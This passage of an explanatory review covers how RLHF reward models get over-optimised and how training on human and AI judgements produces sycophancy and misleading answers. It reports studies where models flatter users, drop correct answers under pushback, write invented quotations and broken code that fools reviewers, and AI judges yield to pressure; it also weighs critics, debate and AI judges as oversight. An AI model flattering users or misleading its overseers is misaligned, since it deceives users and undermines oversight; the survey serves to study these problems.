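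Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the reward score while real quality falls. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with PPO or with best-of-N, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

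The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score for each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and b describes how quickly the damage sets in. For best-of-N, the gain is largest at d = a ÷ 2b and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

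Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but it did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. The KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the base policy. It acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

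Random errors in the reward model do not explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Training will then partly select answers that scored well by chance. If the noise and the quality have equal variance, a gain of 2 points on the proxy brings an average gain of 1 in quality, so quality never falls. For quality to fall, the errors must be of another kind, such as errors that are most common among the highest-scoring answers.

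Besides rising and then falling, true quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, according to 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

How far a developer can safely push also depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues varied without finding a clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

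gain is proportional to √(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is much smaller than ln M, the developer wastes information, and if it is much larger, training starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The experiments followed the same plan as in 2022, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

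Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only slowly. By this rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by about 11%. Collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers also helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that each round helps less than the last. The survey also finds over-optimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

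Both sets of experiments used a model's judgments as the truth, so the labels could be noisy but not biased. Human raters do share biases, and sycophancy is the best-studied effect of those biases.

### What raters' comparisons reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first showed that sycophancy was widespread. The five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and backed down when a user questioned a correct answer. When challenged in this way, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

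To test whether human feedback contributed to sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 points, so the bias towards agreement was modest.

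In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when agreeing with the user conflicts with being truthful. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a short correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model, so an ordinary policy may rarely write agreeing answers this polished.

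People did better than that, but not reliably. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the helpful correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user writes that the Moon landing was staged and asks what the assistant thinks. The base policy endorses this belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores endorsements 0.5 higher than corrections. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means raters would choose the endorsement over the correction 62% of the time, a modest preference.

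The solution above multiplies the probability of each endorsement by exp(0.5β) relative to each correction. With β at 1, the 30% for endorsements becomes 0.3 × 1.65 = 0.495, while the 70% for corrections stays at 0.7. Rescaling so that the two sum to 1 gives endorsements 0.495 ÷ 1.195, or 41%. With β at 4, the multiplier is 7.39 and endorsements rise to 76%. The table gives the percentage of endorsements for this case and two milder ones.

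| β | Starts at 30%, gap of 0.5 | Starts at 30%, gap of 0.2 | Starts at 1%, gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 41 | 34 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 54 | 39 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 76 | 49 | 6.9 |

From the first row to the last, the raters' preference stays the same and only the strength of the optimisation changes. The right-hand column shows that the result also depends on how often the policy endorsed the claim before training. If it almost never did, training has very little to amplify.

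Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

change in the rate of endorsement = covariance of A and exp(β × r) ÷ Z

The covariance, taken over the base policy's answers, is positive when endorsements tend to get larger multipliers than corrections. In the example, it is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.136. Dividing that by 1.195 gives a rise of 11 percentage points, from 30% to 41%.

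When β is small, the condition reduces to whether endorsements have a higher average score than corrections. When β is large, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the remaining one in ten are excellent and score 3. Endorsements then have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If they start at 30% of answers, they rise to 34% with β at 0.5, but fall to 7% with β at 2 because most of the probability moves to the excellent corrections. Conversely, a reward model that scores corrections higher on average may still produce a sycophantic policy if a few flattering answers score extremely well.

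The reward gap between endorsements and corrections depends only on raters' comparisons of one with the other. For each such pair, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the raters' preference into a score gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of these score gaps equals the reward gap if people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited. If the preferences don't fit, a strong enough bias still produces a reward gap, but a weak one may not.

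Even if raters prefer endorsements in most comparisons, training may not make the policy more sycophantic. For example, nine in ten endorsements might beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters would then choose the endorsement in 54% of comparisons, but its reward would be 0.09 lower than the correction's on average, so gentle optimisation would make the policy slightly less sycophantic. Strong optimisation would still favour the nine better endorsements.

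### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from a test set that Sharma and colleagues had built from trivia and other question-answering benchmarks. In some prompts the user hints at an answer. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts the user doubts a reply the assistant has already given. For each prompt the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

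On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then divided the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher and ran best-of-N on a different model's answers. The share of sycophantic answers rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the sorting was based on answers written on instruction, and it correctly predicted the direction of change for answers the other model wrote without such instructions. That other model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it, although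 this compares only one pair of models.

The main weakness is that the researchers instructed the model to support the user in one set of 64 answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the sets may also differ in tone. Reward models that give hesitant answers lower scores might be scoring the agreeing answers higher just for their warmer, more confident style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not control for length or sentiment. The 30% to 40% is therefore only a rough estimate.

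### A penalty for agreeing

The arithmetic suggests a remedy, which is to subtract the gap before training:

corrected reward = r − λ × A, on prompts where the user's belief is false

In the Moon landing example, a penalty λ of 0.5 makes endorsements and corrections score the same, so endorsements stay at 30%, the same as before training, whatever the value of β. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the policy closest to ordinary RLHF among those that endorse false beliefs no more often than the base policy. In general, λ is ln(m1 ÷ m0) ÷ β, where m1 and m0 are the average values of exp(β × r) for endorsements and corrections, and it is zero if the reward already favours corrections.

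Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so a developer would probably use one penalty for all of them, which would be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a penalty of this sort in 2024 and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in training, and it is not known whether it would preserve the other benefits of RLHF.

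Measuring A is harder. The penalty needs a detector that reliably recognises agreement, such as another language model or a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activity. An answer can endorse a belief implicitly, by choosing which facts to mention, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. The developer also has to know that the belief is false, because otherwise the penalty would discourage the assistant from telling users that they are right.

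Training then increases the sycophancy that the detector misses. Suppose it misses the subtlest fifth of the endorsements in the Moon landing example. Before training, 24% of answers are endorsements it flags and 6% are endorsements it misses. With the penalty in place and β at 4, the missed endorsements still get the full multiplier of 7.39 and grow to 32% of answers, while the flagged ones shrink to 17%. A developer who relied on the detector would think sycophancy had fallen by almost a third, when it had risen from 30% to 49%.

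Checking such a detector requires deciding what counts as sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief, which leaves out excessive praise and uncritical emotional support. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that the measurements don't cover how people perceive the answers, although flattery depends partly on that perception.

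### Agreement before any human feedback

Reinforcement learning cannot be the only source of sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found several kinds already present in Claude 2 when that stage of training began. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor feedback to what the user likes and to repeat a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. But when the researchers used best-of-N with the same reward model on an earlier model, it became less likely to repeat mistakes or change an answer to fit the user's suggestion. Optimising against the same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the method of optimisation.

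Studies have disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. The blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's pretrained models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that such studies were measuring two different behaviours.

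The study tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from the pretrained model to the released one, on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts included a claim about the answer from the user, a professor or a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Every pretrained model moved towards the option that the claim named, and a professor's claim moved it further than the unreliable stranger's. Post-training changed the size of these effects but rarely their order. This part of sycophancy therefore comes from pretraining, though some of it may not be deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

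The second behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Most released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce this behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned version gave up correct answers most often, and later training on preference comparisons reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage of training.

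Yao and colleagues also found that post-training makes models hold their answers much more firmly. A firmer model changes its answer less often even if it gives the user's claim as much weight as before, so a test that only counts changed answers can understate its sycophancy. Users will also find it harder to talk the model out of its mistakes. The main experiments covered models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, and the results may not hold for longer conversations or for models that reason before answering.

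This is consistent with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which describes how training changes the rate of agreement and takes the starting rate as given. By their measurements, optimisation should reduce sycophancy on most prompts, since corrections scored higher on 60% to 70% of them. They also assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. With limited data and an imperfect algorithm, ordinary over-optimisation could strengthen or hide the effect.

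### Rating answers to one's own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. Agreement may seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than using separate raters.

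Raters often score replies to their own messages. PRISM's participants did, and so do ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up, a signal that OpenAI has linked to GPT-4o's sycophantic update. But InstructGPT's contractors mostly ranked answers to prompts that customers had written. A direct test would show the same answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, train a reward model on each group's choices, and compare how much each model favours agreement.

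Separate raters would probably not remove the bias entirely. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were judging answers to someone else's misconception, and they still sometimes chose the flattering answer. Using strangers also loses information, because the student who failed a test knows better than they do whether sympathy or a study plan would have helped.

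## Answers that raters cannot check, and help from AI

Raters who share a user's misconception may reward an answer that repeats it. Similarly, when raters lack the time or knowledge to verify an answer, as they often do with long reports, legal questions and computer programs, they reward the answer that looks right. Training then makes the model better at producing answers that look right.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 50% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more polished, so that raters approve 40% of those, overall approval rises to 60% but accuracy doesn't change. To reach 60% through accuracy alone, the model would have to get two-thirds of its answers right. Polish is often easier to learn than accuracy, and it is the only way to raise approval when the model can't work out the right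 answer.

### Confident wording hides mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which errors affect people's ratings. One group of Prolific workers marked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, false statements and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the overall score from the errors. Refusals lowered the score most, while false statements lowered it much less. Workers also agreed least about false statements, which take far more effort to check than refusals.

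As an attention check, some pairs included a text written for a different prompt. Workers marked these texts as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression affected the other judgements.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Workers found fewer false statements than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. Workers reported more false statements in cautious texts than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased, since they were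 checking their own hypothesis.

Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. This evidence comes from only one model, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary. But it fits the later finding by Fein and colleagues that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

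### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on flawed judgements makes its mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

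The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task and then trained it with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers to similar questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

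They then recruited people to judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after the PPO training. For the passages, they hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. For the programs, they recruited ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

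| | Passages, reward from similar questions | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers people approved (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after PPO | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers people accepted, before and after PPO | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so it measures how convincing the mistakes were. In the first column, people reached the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

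The judges tried at least as hard after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540). As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and people were fooled by their mistakes far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

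The judges' comments show how the answers misled them. Before PPO, the model might start an argument by defending one option and finish by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one answer about open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

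The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, the program written after PPO passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program written before PPO passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the student's first test.

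### The attempt to repeat it

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the passage task, the trained model chose option A almost every time, or option B almost every time. The code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models had not received the passage. Neither the trained model nor the reward model could tell which option was correct, so the trained model could raise its reward only by sounding more persuasive.

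They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, complete passages for both the policy and the reward model, and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they went back to truncated passages with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on details of the set-up beyond the missing text.

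In the LessWrong version of the critique, *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, Wen and colleagues argued in reply that cutting long texts is common in reinforcement learning because many companies can't afford the computing power to avoid it. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

Their second argument has some merit, since a reward model without the passage is a crude stand-in for a rater who can't verify an answer. But the people in their study had the passage, and shortening it for the policy doesn't imitate any human limitation. The original paper also presented the set-up as ordinary practice and mentioned neither restriction.

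The critique doesn't dispute that people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but it makes it much less clear how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critique weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people.

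*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that post-training a model to persuade people tended to make its claims less accurate. Among released models, GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI changed the model's post-training between versions, but outsiders can't tell whether human feedback was responsible.

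### A critic for the rater

A model can help raters by pointing out possible flaws and letting them decide. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which belongs to the GPT-4 family. It reads a question and an answer and comments on specific passages of the answer.

Raters who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critic's comment about it is right, so training a critic has the same problem as training an assistant. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractor who added a bug described it and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used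 PPO to train the critic against it.

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that had trained ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time. On code with naturally occurring errors, the figure was 63%, which is probably a better guide to everyday use. The researchers thought people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular Python libraries.

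The critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. A critic that makes more comments catches more real bugs and invents more false ones. OpenAI controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length setting × number of passages commented on

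A higher length setting produces longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also include more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would give the best training data.

OpenAI researchers tested people and CriticGPT together by giving contractors a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept or deleted comments, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were substantially more complete than those contractors wrote alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those contractors wrote alone.

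The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated answers marked as flawless without seeing a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. This comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem. Reading a critique may also make contractors rate more harshly.

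McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on ratings made with the critic's help, so they could not show that this help leads to a better assistant. They warned that a critic might remove some human biases from the ratings but add consistent biases of its own.

OpenAI has since made code review by a model routine. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one of several checks on code that AI systems write faster than people can review. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reported that a model reviews every change OpenAI's developers propose to its internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to the model's comments are positive. A positive reaction shows that a developer liked the comment, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed bug. Trębacz also mentioned the risks that developers will rely too much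 on the reviewer and that models will learn to get past it.

### Help that people follow too readily

Help from a model is useful only if people can tell when the model is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the facts in AI-written answers. An AI assistant improved their accuracy. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

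In the same study, combining AI and human ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone. Suppose an AI rater is confident about 70% of answers and right on 95% of those, but right on only half of the rest. On its own, it is right 81.5% of the time. If people who are right 75% of the time rate the uncertain answers instead, the combined accuracy is 89%.

This calculation assumes that people are as accurate on the uncertain answers as on the others, and that the AI doesn't influence them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items that its system had passed to people because the AI was unsure. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. One form of help, showing people the model's output directly, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI had got right. On the items it had got wrong, their accuracy rose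 by 5.3 points, which could be chance, and they adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which helping people judge a model's answers gave no overall advantage, even though participants in the second were more committed and could search the internet freely. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had found that a person consulting a model did better than either alone. The newer studies used topics that participants were unlikely to know more about than the model did, which is the situation that worries developers most. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes critiques and combined ratings, but warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

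In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about AI agents' mistakes, people reviewed only the errors that AI judges had flagged. This saves a lot of effort, but it reveals much more about the judges' false alarms than about the errors they missed. Similarly, a rater who reads only a critic's comments can catch its false alarms much more easily than the errors it missed.

### Letting two models argue

A single AI adviser can mislead a rater, so researchers have also tried debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Each model can strengthen its case by exposing the other's false claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from one model that argued for the right answer half the time lowered it by 1.3%.

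*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily have been chance. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. That fall might also be chance.

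Developers could use debate to produce training rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a setup where a strong model proposes an answer, another model agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge then scores the answer. It cites earlier experiments on four games, where debate worked better than the other methods tested. Every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger, and nobody has shown that debate will still work for models far more capable than their judges.

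### Written principles and AI judges

If people can't check enough answers, they can write down what they want and have a model do the checking. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in December 2022. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and the developers train a reward model on its choices instead of raters'. Anthropic used these AI judgements for harmlessness and people's comparisons for helpfulness.

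Written rules had already changed what developers asked human raters to do. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic had earlier let its crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In 2022, DeepMind asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Such a question usually has a right answer, so a model can often answer it as well as a person. It is much harder to write a specific rule for whether a reply to the student who failed a test is comforting enough.

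OpenAI also rewards answers that fit its Model Spec. Companies publish much less about who writes their principles, how they resolve conflicts between principles, and how often people check the AI judges' verdicts. Using AI judges gives the people who write the principles more influence than any rater had, because a model applies the same ambiguous sentence to millions of answers.

AI judges can be very useful for work that people couldn't do on the same scale. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), researchers supervised two AI annotators, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and tested them on a sample of 10,000 chat transcripts. They noted that a thorough human review of even one transcript can take extensive research. But these annotators were much more capable than the models in the transcripts, whereas a developer training its best model has no stronger model to judge it.

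Mistakes in AI feedback can also go unnoticed for a long time. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings, that people found only by reading the data months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Developers therefore need careful human labels to compare with an AI judge's. They also need to know how often people agree with one another, but a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that most major papers on RLHF don't report this.

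### Defining success once

Rubrics and automatic checks let people define success in advance, so nobody has to judge each answer. They work well when the definition covers the ways an answer can fail. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a model rewarded for passing the two easiest tests could earn the reward with broken code, while training against all the tests made the programs more accurate.

A faulty program is less likely to pass all its tests when there are more of them. For example, a program that gives the wrong result on one input in ten will pass two tests with random inputs 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), but will pass 34 such tests only about 3% of the time. Real tests are less effective than this, because people tend to choose simple inputs and bugs tend to occur on unusual ones.

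Checks can also catch some of the tricks that fooled Wen and colleagues' judges. A program could search the passage for every quotation in an answer and reject the answer if any were invented, more reliably than a person with three minutes. It would not reject an answer that quotes real sentences selectively. A rubric could include a criterion for selective quotation, but another model would have to apply it, and a persuasive argument might fool that model as it fooled the judges. Expert-written rubrics also cover only what the experts thought of.

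### Fifteen AI judges

Wu's swapped-answer experiment found that people seldom object when an answer they rejected is presented as their choice. Wu ran a related test on fifteen AI judges from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each judge picked one answer from each of 200 pairs in HH-RLHF and explained its choice. Wu then sent a second message that congratulated the judge as if it had picked the other answer and asked for more detail.

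Nine of the fifteen accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 rejected an answer as unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred this answer, it praised it as focused and clear.

The judges did much worse under social pressure. Wu reported their choice correctly, but added that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median judge of the thirteen included gave up its choice in 91.4% of trials. Wu left out two other judges because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false report of their choice.

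Wu then had the judges give only a letter, with no reasoning, before they received the false report. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. It had probably been noticing the error by comparing the report with its own earlier explanation. Acceptance rose significantly for only four of the fifteen judges, and six still noticed the error almost every time, presumably by rereading the answers.

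Giving up a choice isn't always a mistake, because many of these pairs are close and the first choice may have been wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. When the user asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4.1 abandoned 33.1% of its wrong answers and 10.2% of its right ones. When the user confidently asserted another answer, it abandoned 82.1% of its wrong answers and 46.6% of its right ones.

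Developers don't normally argue with their AI judges, and a judge that scores each answer once never receives a second message. But if confident assertions in an answer sway the judge, a policy trained against it can earn reward by writing them, much as Wen and colleagues' models did with people. Wu did not put people under the same pressure, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would stick to their choices any better. It does give developers good reason to keep their own opinions out of a judge's prompt and to test each judge separately, since the fifteen judges differed so much.

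### Judgements that still need people

People are hardest to replace when the answer depends on what someone wants, as with the student who failed a test, because an AI judge can only apply somebody's view. People also have to decide which principles a model should follow and what to do when two conflict. Machines are better suited to checking facts, running code and looking for specific rule violations, as long as people regularly check a sample of their work, including answers the machines did not flag.

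Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should ask what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. In Cheng's view, "better" depends on the user, the situation and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. Raters' choices then teach the model cues that merely accompany quality, such as agreement with the user. Each prohibition, by contrast, can be checked separately, and each new one narrows the range of permitted answers. Cheng argues that with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable, because the model already learned to write sensible text in pretraining.

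There is some evidence for this. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng cites a method that penalises wrong reasoning in mathematics without rewarding correct reasoning and performs as well as PPO. Cheng also cites Constitutional AI, whose principles are mostly prohibitions. But Cheng's is a position paper with no new experiments, and in mathematics wrong answers can be found with an answer key. The paper's claim that Claude is less sycophantic than other models relies on a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including Claude.

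A rule against false statements is also easy to write but hard to enforce. Hosking and colleagues found that workers agreed least on factual errors, and that confident wording hid them. Prohibitions can conflict, although Cheng assumes they fit together. A rule against dangerous instructions and a rule against refusing reasonable requests can both apply to a question about household chemicals, and someone has to decide which matters more. Without the second rule, a model could satisfy every prohibition by refusing to answer.

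Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need preference data, and recommends prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This narrower proposal is reasonable, and might reduce sycophancy if developers could reliably detect when an answer endorses something false. It would not help them choose between the two replies to the student, because neither breaks a rule.

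## Testing with people before release and learning from users afterwards

Developers ask people to try each new version of an assistant before release and collect users' reactions afterwards. OpenAI did both for an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Most of the people who tried it before release liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

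### The order of the checks

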